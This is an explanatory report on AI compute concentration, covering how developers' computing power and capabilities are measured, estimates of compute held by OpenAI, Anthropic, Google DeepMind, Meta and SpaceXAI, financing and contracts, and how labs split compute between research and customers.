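# Compute concentration and how far the leading AI developers could pull ahead

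## The question and the measures it uses

Compute concentration is the gathering of the world's AI computing power in a few companies. Training an advanced AI model takes very large numbers of specialised chips, and only a handful of developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, can afford them at the largest scale. These companies also use their own models to write code and run experiments for the next generation. More computing power may therefore help a developer in two ways, by letting it train a bigger model and run more AI systems to develop the model after that.

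The question is whether one developer's systems could become far better than everyone else's, and far better than human experts, while daily life looks much the same. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on AI beyond the human level, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) reduce much of the debate to how much computing power will exist at a given date and how much capability it will produce. They consider the first easier to forecast because it has grown steadily for a decade. The second depends heavily on what counts as capability and who is compared with whom.

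### Four gaps

People who claim that the leader is pulling ahead may be making any of four comparisons. The most familiar one compares the best developer with its closest rival. This gap determines who wins customers and, in the extreme case, whether one company or state could overpower the others.

A different gap separates the best model from models built on a small fixed budget, which *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) calls "meek models". Meek models improve each year because the same money buys faster chips and better methods. If they stay close to the frontier, a university or a criminal group can have a model roughly as capable as those of the richest companies. This gap can be wide even when the richest companies are level with each other.

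The comparison with human experts does not measure a developer's lead over its rivals. For example, ten equally good developers could all build systems that outperform human professionals, while a developer far ahead of its competitors could still build systems worse than a competent professional. The result also depends on the task. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended the capability tests of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, some capabilities kept growing exponentially, but when AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, the staff judged none of them useful. The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

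Finally, a company's best internal model may be well ahead of the best model that the public can use. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data in 2026. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the evidence included test scores for three internal models better than any the public had seen (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI systems building better AI systems). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how wide the gap is. The gap will probably last. Of the 20 interviewees who clearly addressed the point in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only a fifth expected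 public release.

Hidden models distort the other comparisons too. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi points out that Anthropic's public models alone are consistent with one jump and an otherwise unchanged pace, but that this pattern no longer holds once the internal models are included. Companies also use their public models internally, so *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) reserves the word "unreleased" for models that outsiders cannot get, which are the ones that cause the distortion.

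### Compute and effective compute

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train, study and run AI models. In training, a developer feeds a model huge amounts of text, code and other data and adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs improve. Inference is running a trained model, either for paying customers or for the developer's own researchers. Training and inference use the same chips, so time that chips spend serving customers is unavailable for experiments.

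Chips differ in speed, so the number of chips is a poor measure of computing power. The research organisation Epoch AI (2026) instead converts fleets into H100-equivalents (H100e), named after Nvidia's H100 chip. It divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations, a fast, low-precision kind of arithmetic, by the H100's rate, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak rate, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e.

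Epoch counts the compute a developer uses, regardless of who owns it. Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of theirs from cloud companies. Google rents out a large portion of its chips or puts them to other uses, so those chips don't count toward Google DeepMind's compute. A developer's compute share is the fraction of the world's operating AI compute that it uses. Developers rarely disclose how much compute they have, so Epoch often has to infer it from electrical capacity and spending. Its figures for Google DeepMind and Meta are especially uncertain.

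Peak speed is also an imperfect guide to useful work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Two fleets with equal H100e can therefore run quite different numbers of AI researchers.

Developers can also get more from the same chips through algorithmic progress, which is any improvement that lets them reach a given capability with less compute. For example, Genewein and colleagues write that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, has since fallen by about a factor of three a year. If a company keeps one million H100e and triples the efficiency of its methods, it can do what would have taken three million H100e with the old methods. Its effective compute, which is its physical compute multiplied by the efficiency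 gain, is then three million H100e.

Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly growth factors: 1.5 for computation per dollar, 2.5 for spending on hardware and 3 for algorithms. The product is 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold increase in effective compute each year. The algorithmic factor is the least certain, and they also cite an estimate of 6 for it, which would double the product.

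Efficiency varies between developers as well as over time, so a ranking by chips need not match a ranking by effective compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates how much benchmark performance developers obtain from each unit of compute. By its estimates, DeepSeek was 2.3 times as efficient as small developers and Microsoft was 60.5 times as efficient. Even among models from the same developer, those at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. These differences are a good reason not to infer capability from chip counts alone. They don't reliably show who has the best general methods, because some of the spread may reflect specialisation or tuning for particular tasks.

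### Two measures of capability

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems, and it can't distinguish good models from better ones once they all score near 100%. Epoch AI addresses this by combining 41 benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Many models have results on several of the benchmarks, and a statistical model uses these overlaps to estimate how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is. A model scores higher if it does well on the harder benchmarks.

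Epoch AI set the index's scale arbitrarily, so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful, so a model at 150 is not 15% better than one at 130. In theory, a ten-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but other quantities of interest may not change in proportion to the score. When Epoch launched the index, a five-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon.

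Small differences in scores may not be meaningful, since the 90% intervals around the top models are about six points wide in Epoch AI's data of September 2026. Developers can also tune models to do well on popular benchmarks. There is some evidence that makers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone may download and run, do this more aggressively. If so, the index understates how far they trail.

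The time horizon ties capability to human work. METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. Skilled professionals attempt a set of tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times as each task's length. AI agents then try the same tasks, six runs each. For every agent METR fits an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to task length, which one can write as

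P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the human time, β sets how steeply success falls off, and h is the 50% time horizon, the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. An 80% horizon comes from the same curve and is shorter.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long the tasks take people; agents usually finish much faster. An agent with this horizon may still fail at some two-hour jobs. METR's tasks are tidy and automatically scored, and its human times are closer to those of a new hire than of someone who knows the project. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved about a third, and solved the rest inconsistently.

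Trends in the time horizon are more robust than its exact values. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error as large as the variation between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the task set used for its 2026 chart.

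The same gap can also look trivial or enormous depending on the measure. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes two engineers who use coding agents. One checks the code at short, regular intervals and wants fewer mistakes within each interval, where success cannot exceed 100%. The other wants the agent to complete the longest tasks it can with tolerable reliability, and task length has no ceiling. If a task consists of independent steps and a better model cuts the error rate per step from 1% to 0.1%, the success rate on a ten-step task rises from about 90% to 99%, which the first engineer may barely notice. For the second engineer, the length of task that the agent completes half the time rises from about 69 steps to about 693.

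### Lead, rate and gap

A lead is a length of time: how long a follower takes to reach the leader's present capability. A capability gap is the difference between the two at one moment, on some stated measure. When both advance at the same steady rate, a simple relation connects them:

gap = lead × rate of progress.

According to Epoch AI, the best models have gained about 15 index points a year since April 2024, up from about 8 before. At that rate, a four-month lead equals about 5 points, which is less than the width of the uncertainty interval around a top model's score. METR (2026) estimates that time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, so a developer four months ahead would have a horizon nearly twice its rival's.

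If progress ran ten times faster and the lead stayed at four months, the leader would be about 50 points ahead. In Epoch's data, that is roughly the gap between GPT-3.5 Turbo in June 2023 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The follower's customers would be using something like a chatbot from three years ago while the leader's customers had the current best.

Ten is an assumption chosen to show the arithmetic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that growth on Anthropic's own version of the index has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If Epoch's 15 points a year sped up by the same factor, a four-month lead would be worth nine or ten points. It is uncertain whether a lead would stay the same length as progress sped up, since followers can copy methods and have AI systems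 of their own.

Most published leads measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level, because nobody can yet observe when the follower will catch up. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, for instance, lists a finding of October 2026 that the best open-weight model on cybersecurity was at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. This measure can mislead when developers' speeds diverge. Suppose two developers are four months apart, both gaining 15 points a year, and only the leader accelerates to 150 points a year. Four months later, the follower has just reached the level the leader held when it sped up, so the measured lead is still four months. But the gap is now 50 points, which the follower would need 40 months to cover at 15 points a year.

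### From chips to social effects

The supply of chips limits how much compute exists, and money and contracts determine which developers use it. Each developer divides its share between research and serving customers. Its research compute multiplied by the efficiency of its methods is its effective compute, and more effective compute produces more capable models. Rivals then close some of the gap by copying, hiring and waiting for cheaper chips, while stronger internal models may speed up the leader's research and so make each month of its lead more valuable. Much of this can happen out of public view, because internal use comes before public release, or "upstream" of it, as *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) puts it. Released systems change society only as businesses, public bodies and households adopt them and reorganize work around them, which eventually affects output,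 employment or public life. Revenue from those users helps pay for more chips.

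## How concentrated AI computing power is

### Owners and users

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle are the five largest hyperscalers, companies that run data centres on a very large scale. Epoch AI estimates that together they owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts Google's share of the world total at about a quarter and Meta's at about a tenth.

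OpenAI and Anthropic barely appear in these figures because they rent nearly all their chips, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts a chip that Anthropic rents from Amazon as Amazon's. Hyperscalers also use chips in their own AI labs and in products such as recommender systems, which choose the posts and ads people see. Epoch doesn't know whether rentals, internal labs or products use the most chips. Microsoft and Amazon own far more compute than OpenAI rents, but their internal labs appear to be much less advanced than Google's or Meta's, so ownership is a poor guide to who can build the best model. It is a better guide to who could withhold chips from a developer or raise the price.

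Epoch's ownership data also put an upper limit on China's share. Owners other than the five hyperscalers held 29% of the recorded total, including nearly 3% in SpaceX's Memphis data centres, so Chinese companies owned at most about 26%. Their recorded share must be lower, because the remainder also includes specialist cloud companies such as CoreWeave and many smaller owners.

Recorded ownership understates the compute that Chinese developers can use. Epoch AI counts Huawei's chips and the weaker chips that Nvidia and AMD designed to comply with American export controls, but it leaves out smuggled chips. It also attributes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad to their foreign owners. Chinese developers do have less AI income to spend on compute. Epoch found in October 2026 that China's six leading AI firms earned about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

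### The five largest users

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five American developers were using at the end of 2025. Epoch's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains the method and adds estimates for 2024. Epoch believes these five had more compute than any other AI developers. The table gives its median estimates, and the shares are those estimates divided by a world total of 16 million H100e.

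| Developer | End of 2024 (H100e) | End of 2025 (H100e) | 90% interval for 2025 | Share of world total, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 1,743,000 | 1.25–2.19 million | 10.9% |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 1.01–2.55 million | 9.9% |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 0.84–1.72 million | 7.4% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 0.61–1.64 million | 6.2% |
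| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 203,000 | 635,000 | 0.59–0.79 million | 4.0% |

For SpaceXAI the table uses the figure in Epoch's documentation; the announcement gives 615,000.

The world total is also uncertain because it depends on how long cloud companies take to install chips after delivery. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. If installation takes one quarter, only the chips sold by the end of September, about 16 million H100e, were running at the end of the year. If it takes two quarters, the total falls to about 12 million and OpenAI's share rises to 14.5%.

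The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the world total. The other 62% went to uses such as smaller developers' language models, open-weight models run by companies, recommender systems, and AI for images, biology and robotics. Epoch doesn't attempt a full breakdown.

It isn't clear which developer had the most compute. OpenAI's median is only 10% above Google DeepMind's, and DeepMind's interval extends well above and below OpenAI's median. A year earlier, DeepMind had the higher median. OpenAI's median is less than three times that of SpaceXAI, which ranks fifth. That gap is small for fleets that quadruple in a year. At that pace, SpaceXAI would need about nine months to reach OpenAI's end-of-2025 level.

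Epoch considers it almost certain that OpenAI had substantially more computing power than Anthropic, even though their intervals overlap between 1.25 and 1.72 million. Both estimates depend on the same assumptions about how much computing a megawatt supports, so an error there would move them in the same direction. OpenAI had also raised about 50% more money in 2025.

Between the end of 2024 and the end of 2025, the sum of the median estimates for the five developers grew 4.2-fold, while the world's stock of AI computing power roughly tripled. This implies that their combined share rose from a little over a quarter to 38%. The 2024 estimates are rougher than those for 2025, especially for DeepMind and Meta, so the size of the increase is less certain than its direction.

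### From electricity and money to chips

OpenAI has disclosed how much electrical capacity the data centres it uses have had. The total tripled during 2024, from 0.2 to 0.6 gigawatts (GW), and then reached 1.9 GW by the end of 2025. To convert these figures into H100e, Epoch needs to know how much power each type of chip uses and which types OpenAI has.

An H100 takes about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other computing equipment. Nvidia's newer GB200 takes about 2,090 watts but does the work of 2.53 H100s. One megawatt can therefore run about 690 H100e of the older chip or 1,210 H100e of the newer one. OpenAI mostly rents on contracts lasting several years, so Epoch assumes that the chips it added each year resembled Nvidia's sales at the time. By the end of 2025 this gives about three older chips for every two new ones, or about 945 H100e per megawatt:

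1,900 MW × 945 H100e per MW ≈ 1.8 million H100e.

Epoch's full model, which also includes even older chips and samples thousands of possible values for the uncertain inputs, gives a median estimate of 1.74 million. One uncertainty is whether OpenAI's gigawatt figures cover only the computers or also cooling and other building overhead. Epoch assigns a 10% chance to the figures including overhead, which would lower the estimate.

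Epoch can also start from spending:

H100e = yearly spending rate ÷ (price of one H100e for an hour × 8,760 hours).

Epoch estimates that Anthropic had about 209,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) at the end of 2024, based on spending of $3.58 billion a year and a price of $1.95 per H100e-hour. For OpenAI at the end of 2025, spending implies 1.64 million H100e, close to the 1.74 million estimated from electricity. This agreement is reassuring, but the two methods differed more a year earlier, at 506,000 and 384,000.

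The estimate for Anthropic has a weaker basis, a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW at the end of 2025. OpenAI was presenting its own larger capacity as a competitive advantage, so it had a reason to understate Anthropic's. About half of Anthropic's power went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which deliver about 750 H100e per megawatt, against nearly 980 for the rest of its fleet. The resulting average of 865 gives 1.19 million H100e. Raising Trainium2's share from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate by only 15%, so the exact mix matters little.

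Anthropic's spending fits the memo's capacity figures less well. It reportedly spent 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute in 2025, although the memo puts its electrical capacity at about 75% of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added much of its compute late in the year, or paid less for it. The higher figure has some independent support, because a single Amazon campus in Indiana held about 470,000 H100e that Epoch believes were mainly or entirely for Anthropic.

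Compute use is even harder to estimate for Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, because neither is a separate company with its own compute bill. Epoch starts with Google's total compute, about 5 million H100e, and estimates that 69% of it was running. Google's finance chief has disclosed that about half of the company's machine-learning compute serves the cloud business. Epoch guesses that DeepMind's models and research used 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, or 46% overall. The true share could plausibly be anywhere from a third to two-thirds, which accounts for much of the width of the interval for DeepMind's compute.

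Meta had about 1.7 million H100e of its own chips running, and Epoch estimates that its AI lab used about half of that, plus a small rented amount. That share is based largely on analysts' estimates, some from offhand remarks on a podcast, and Epoch calls it rough. The line between work on frontier models and work on advertising systems is also unclear, so better data on Google's and Meta's chips wouldn't fully settle how much computing power their labs have.

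SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because SpaceX has published details of its Memphis data centres. Most of the remaining doubt is about whether a second group of chips at Colossus 2, the newer site, had started running by the end of December.

### How far the leaders' share could rise

If a developer adds compute faster than the world does, its share rises, and this can't continue indefinitely. Epoch illustrates the point with two developers that start with 20% of the world's compute between them, roughly the position of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2025. Their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples. After t years their share is

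20% × (4/3)^t.

The table follows the example for five years, with the world's compute set to 100 at the start.

| Year | World | Two leaders | Everyone else | Leaders' share | Growth of everyone else in that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 80 | 20% | – |
| 1 | 300 | 80 | 220 | 27% | 2.8× |
| 2 | 900 | 320 | 580 | 36% | 2.6× |
| 3 | 2,700 | 1,280 | 1,420 | 47% | 2.4× |
| 4 | 8,100 | 5,120 | 2,980 | 63% | 2.1× |
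| 5 | 24,300 | 20,480 | 3,820 | 84% | 1.3× |

Epoch rounds the leaders' final share of 84% to about 80%. Everyone else's share would fall from 80% to 16%, but their compute would still grow 48-fold. They would barely notice losing share in the first three years, because their compute would more than double each year. In the fifth year it would grow by only 28%. To maintain their growth rate in the sixth year, the leaders would need more compute than the whole world had, so their growth would have to slow before then.

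The result is very sensitive to the growth rates. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total stock also settled at 2.5-fold annual growth while the leaders kept quadrupling theirs, they would hold 80% of it in three years. With the same total growth, if the leaders slowed to threefold, they would hold only about half after five years. The example is therefore stronger evidence that the current gap in growth rates is temporary than that two companies will end up with 80% of the world's compute.

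### What limits the total

Once the leaders use most of the world's compute, their compute can grow only about as fast as the total. The total depends on how much companies spend on chips and data centres, and on how much computing each dollar buys. Hyperscalers have been increasing their capital spending by about 70% a year, and AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. At those rates, the compute they buy grows about 2.2-fold a year (1.7 × 1.3). Epoch's range for the growth of total capacity is two- to threefold, below the fourfold growth that OpenAI achieved in 2024 and 2025.

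The leaders could keep growing their compute fourfold a year without gaining share only if the whole industry more than doubled its capital spending every year, even after allowing for better chips. Epoch expects spending to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, nearly 1% of the world's economic output. If spending were $1 trillion in 2027 and only doubled each year, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch thinks such growth is feasible only if AI starts to accelerate economic growth dramatically. Otherwise, the leaders' growth would slow, but they would still add compute every year, because chips keep improving and even flat spending adds to the stock.

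The hyperscalers are already close to spending all the cash their businesses bring in. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists a June 2026 finding that their combined capital spending was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of that year. From that point, further growth in spending would require borrowing, selling new shares or drawing on savings from earlier years.

Lenders have so far been willing to finance AI compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. In the largest deal, investors committed $34.5 billion to a company created for the purpose, which buys Google's TPU chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments go towards the debt. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom, which helps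 produce the chips, covers most of the remaining losses on $30 billion of the loans. The largest group of lenders with this protection accepted 5.75% interest, while those without it, who are also repaid last, asked for 8.5%.

This arrangement lets a developer obtain far more compute than it could pay for upfront. It also lets suppliers with strong finances help some developers grow faster than others by guaranteeing their debts. Epoch concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. It could still become a limit a few years later, when the sums would be many times larger.

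Building more computing capacity takes time, however much money a developer has. In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (September 2025), Epoch AI estimated that a developer could rent a modest number of chips almost immediately and buy tens of thousands in about six months, but that a new data centre takes one to two years. An investment of around $300 billion may require new chip factories, which take four to five years to build. Each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year of waiting, which Epoch estimated would delay a trillion-dollar computing cluster from about 2030 to about 2035.

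Part of the argument is that investors want to see returns from one expansion before they pay for a much bigger one, so longer construction delays their decision on the next one. Some projects have gone much faster, such as SpaceXAI's first Memphis data centre, which took 122 days. The predicted slowdown was not yet visible in OpenAI's budget a year later. Epoch had assumed that OpenAI's compute grew 2.2-fold a year, but the company's president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. Worldwide additions of computing power show some signs of slowing, but these aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

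### Contracts and plans in late 2026

The estimates for the end of 2025 were well out of date by autumn 2026. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, more than OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2025.

Anthropic has been gaining on OpenAI in compute spending. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That is an annual rate of almost $40 billion, which was still below the $50 billion OpenAI planned to spend for the year, but much closer than in 2025. Spending is only a rough guide to compute, because chips get cheaper over time and the two companies rent different kinds of chips on different terms.

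Anthropic's contracts indicate how much more it intends to use. It made its S-1, the prospectus that American companies file before selling shares to the public, available on 26 October 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* adds up the compute deals in the filing and gets $782–807 billion. They include:

- about $161 billion in rent for TPU systems leased from Broadcom
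- up to $120.5 billion for Nvidia chips at SpaceXAI
- at least $114.5 billion for Google's cloud
- at least $110 billion for Amazon's cloud.

These sums aren't a reliable measure of future compute. Anthropic left the total blank in the filing and gave no capacities in gigawatts. Adding the deals together also mixes firm obligations with spending that may never happen, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* points out about a similar estimate by MarketWatch. Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, based on an earlier confidential version of the prospectus, put the total at at least $518 billion, of which Anthropic had to pay about 80% whether or not it used the capacity.

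A few deals include a physical quantity. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) reports that the Amazon agreement secures up to 5 GW, more than three times what Anthropic had at the end of 2025. Tom's Hardware calculates that the five biggest deals would cost about $103 billion a year once the suppliers had delivered everything, more than twice Anthropic's annualised revenue in the second quarter. If that revenue doesn't keep growing, Anthropic will have trouble paying for the share of world compute it has reserved.

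Several of these suppliers also compete with Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft invest in it, rent it chips and sell its models, while developing models of their own. Anthropic warned in the confidential prospectus that their interests "may not be fully aligned" with its own, and that it would suffer if they cut its compute or raised the price. Long contracts reduce this risk. For instance, neither Anthropic nor Broadcom can cancel the TPU leases unless there is a default.

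The SpaceXAI deal offers much less protection because either side can cancel on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027. When SpaceX disclosed the deal in May 2026, the price was $1.25 billion a month, or nearly $45 billion over three years, and Verdict's *Anthropic secures $45bn SpaceX deal for Claude AI computing power* reports that either company could end it with 90 days' notice. The maximum price had grown to $84.5 billion in the confidential prospectus and to $120.5 billion in the public one. After full delivery, expected in December 2026, the deal will cost about $3.1 billion a month, nearly as much as Anthropic spent on all its compute in the third quarter.

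Compute can therefore move between rivals much faster than anyone can build a data centre. The first part of the deal gave Anthropic all of Colossus 1, SpaceX's older Memphis site, which has about 280,000 H100e. Epoch estimates that SpaceXAI had about 1.1 million H100e left in Memphis in mid-2026, and Google has agreed to rent roughly another 280,000 from October. If SpaceX took back Anthropic's capacity, it could give its own developers more compute while leaving a competitor with less. Anthropic would have to replace that capacity, and short-term compute usually costs more. But SpaceX would lose a very large customer, and renting out chips is now an important part of its business.

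OpenAI expects its electrical capacity to reach the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. Epoch calculates that if this means 12 GW by the end of the year, capacity will have grown 2.5-fold annually since 2025, somewhat slower than before. Blockport's *OpenAI says 1.9 GW compute; Anthropic cites deals, $30B* reports a further target of 30 GW by 2030. Going from 12 GW to 30 GW in three years requires growth of only 36% a year, so OpenAI's targets imply that its electrical capacity will grow much more slowly after 2027. Its computing power would grow faster than its electrical capacity, because each new generation of chips does more with the same electricity. In the same document, OpenAI projected that Anthropic would have 7–8 GW by the end of 2027.

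These trends are broadly in line with the compute forecast that accompanied *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress. It predicted that the largest two or three developers would each hold 15–20% of the world's AI compute by the end of 2027. If OpenAI's compute quadruples each year in 2026 and 2027 while the world's total triples each year, its share will rise from 11% to 19%. Anthropic's share would rise from 7% to 13% at the same pace, and would pass 15% if its compute grew about 4.3-fold a year. Google DeepMind, whose median estimated share is 10%, would need about 3.7-fold growth a year to reach 15%. Google will own enough chips for this if it keeps its share of about a quarter of the world's total, but it would have to give DeepMind a larger part of them, leaving less for cloud customers or its other products.

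## How developers divide compute between research and customers

A developer's total compute is a poor guide to how quickly it can improve its models, because much of that compute may be used for other things. The same chips can process customers' requests, train a model for release or run experiments, which are often small training runs that test an idea before the developer uses it at full scale. They can also generate training data, for example when a model writes thousands of solutions to a problem and the developer keeps the correct ones to train its next model. And they can run AI agents that write code and carry out experiments for the developer's researchers.

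Developers can quickly change how they divide compute between research and customers. Anthropic manages its chips as a single pool and assigns them wherever they are most productive, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). Anthropic doesn't disclose how it decides.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI spend on research

Anthropic's IPO filing gives unusually detailed public evidence. Tom's Hardware used it to divide the company's compute spending as follows.

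| Use of compute | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers, at most | $1.02 billion (44%) | $2.38 billion (27%) |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion (5%) | $0.64 billion (7%) |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion (51%) | $5.93 billion (66%) |
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |

The figure for paying customers is Anthropic's cost of revenue, which is mainly the cost of running Claude for them. Cost of revenue can include other expenses, so 27% is an upper limit. The research figure is what remains after subtracting paid and free use, so it includes everything Anthropic's own staff do with Claude, even tasks unrelated to research, such as summarising a contract. Neither figure includes the commission that cloud companies take for reselling Claude, which counts as sales and marketing.

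Over that year, Anthropic's spending on training, research and internal use grew almost fivefold, while its spending on serving customers grew 2.3-fold. Its research compute was therefore growing faster than its total compute.

Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). That is more than it spent in the whole first half, but the total doesn't show how the split between research and customers changed. If paying customers still accounted for 27%, serving them cost about $2.7 billion. If all the growth since the second quarter went to customers, their share rose to almost 60%.

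Spending also overstates how much Anthropic's computing power grew. About half of the third-quarter total, $5.0 billion, paid for compute rented at short notice. This was much more expensive than compute under long contracts, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Revenue per dollar of compute fell from $2.08 in the second quarter to about $1.71 in the third.

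Epoch AI estimates that about half of OpenAI's 2025 compute spending went to research. This share isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's because the two companies have accounted differently for sales through cloud companies. When someone uses Claude through Amazon or Google, Anthropic pays for the compute and books all the revenue. Epoch AI estimates that such use took roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025. When someone used OpenAI's models through Microsoft that year, OpenAI didn't pay for the compute and booked only a fifth of the revenue. Epoch's high estimate is that Microsoft's compute for serving these models was a quarter the size of OpenAI's own fleet. Counting that compute as OpenAI's would lower its research share from 50% to 40%.

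Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than to the final training runs of released models. It later found that final training runs were also a minority of research compute spending at MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers. In theory, a company that copies leading developers' methods needs fewer experiments and can put more of its research compute into final training runs. MiniMax's spending fits this theory but Z.ai's doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the question. Still, outsiders who estimate a developer's research effort from the size of its latest training run will miss more than half of it.

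### Earning money or improving the next model

Revenue from serving customers pays for future chips. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving and earned $16.3 billion in revenue. After serving costs, partner fees and marketing, it kept nearly $11 billion, or about 66% of revenue. This more than covered its research compute, but after salaries and other expenses Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million.

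These figures suggest that moving chips from research to customers would be very profitable in the short run. Anthropic says it doesn't have enough compute to meet customer demand. It could have met more of this demand by running fewer experiments, so it seems to have given up revenue to keep improving its models. A developer that stopped research could earn more for a few months, but its customers would leave once a rival released a better model at a similar price.

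The extra revenue would probably be smaller than the average suggests, because paying customers probably already include those who value the model most. Prices are also falling. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

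It also takes time to turn revenue into research compute. Anthropic bought much of its 2026 computing capacity 12 to 18 months in advance. A developer that earns more today must either pay a premium to rent chips immediately or wait until next year for the extra research compute.

For example, suppose developer A has 1.5 million H100e and uses 60% for customers, while developer B has 1 million and uses 25% for customers. Suppose also that each H100e serving customers earns enough in a year to add one more H100e to the fleet, and that neither developer changes its split.

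| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Total compute now | 1,500,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Serving customers | 900,000 | 250,000 |
| Research compute now | 600,000 | 750,000 |
| Total compute after a year | 2,400,000 | 1,250,000 |
| Research compute after a year | 960,000 | 938,000 |

B starts with a third less total compute than A but uses 25% more for research. A year later, A narrowly leads in research compute too, because it had more chips earning money. B could stay ahead if investors paid for another 500,000 H100e, which would give it 1.3 million for research after a year, well ahead of A. Investors might agree to that if B's models were already better, so a temporary research lead can help a company raise the money to extend it.

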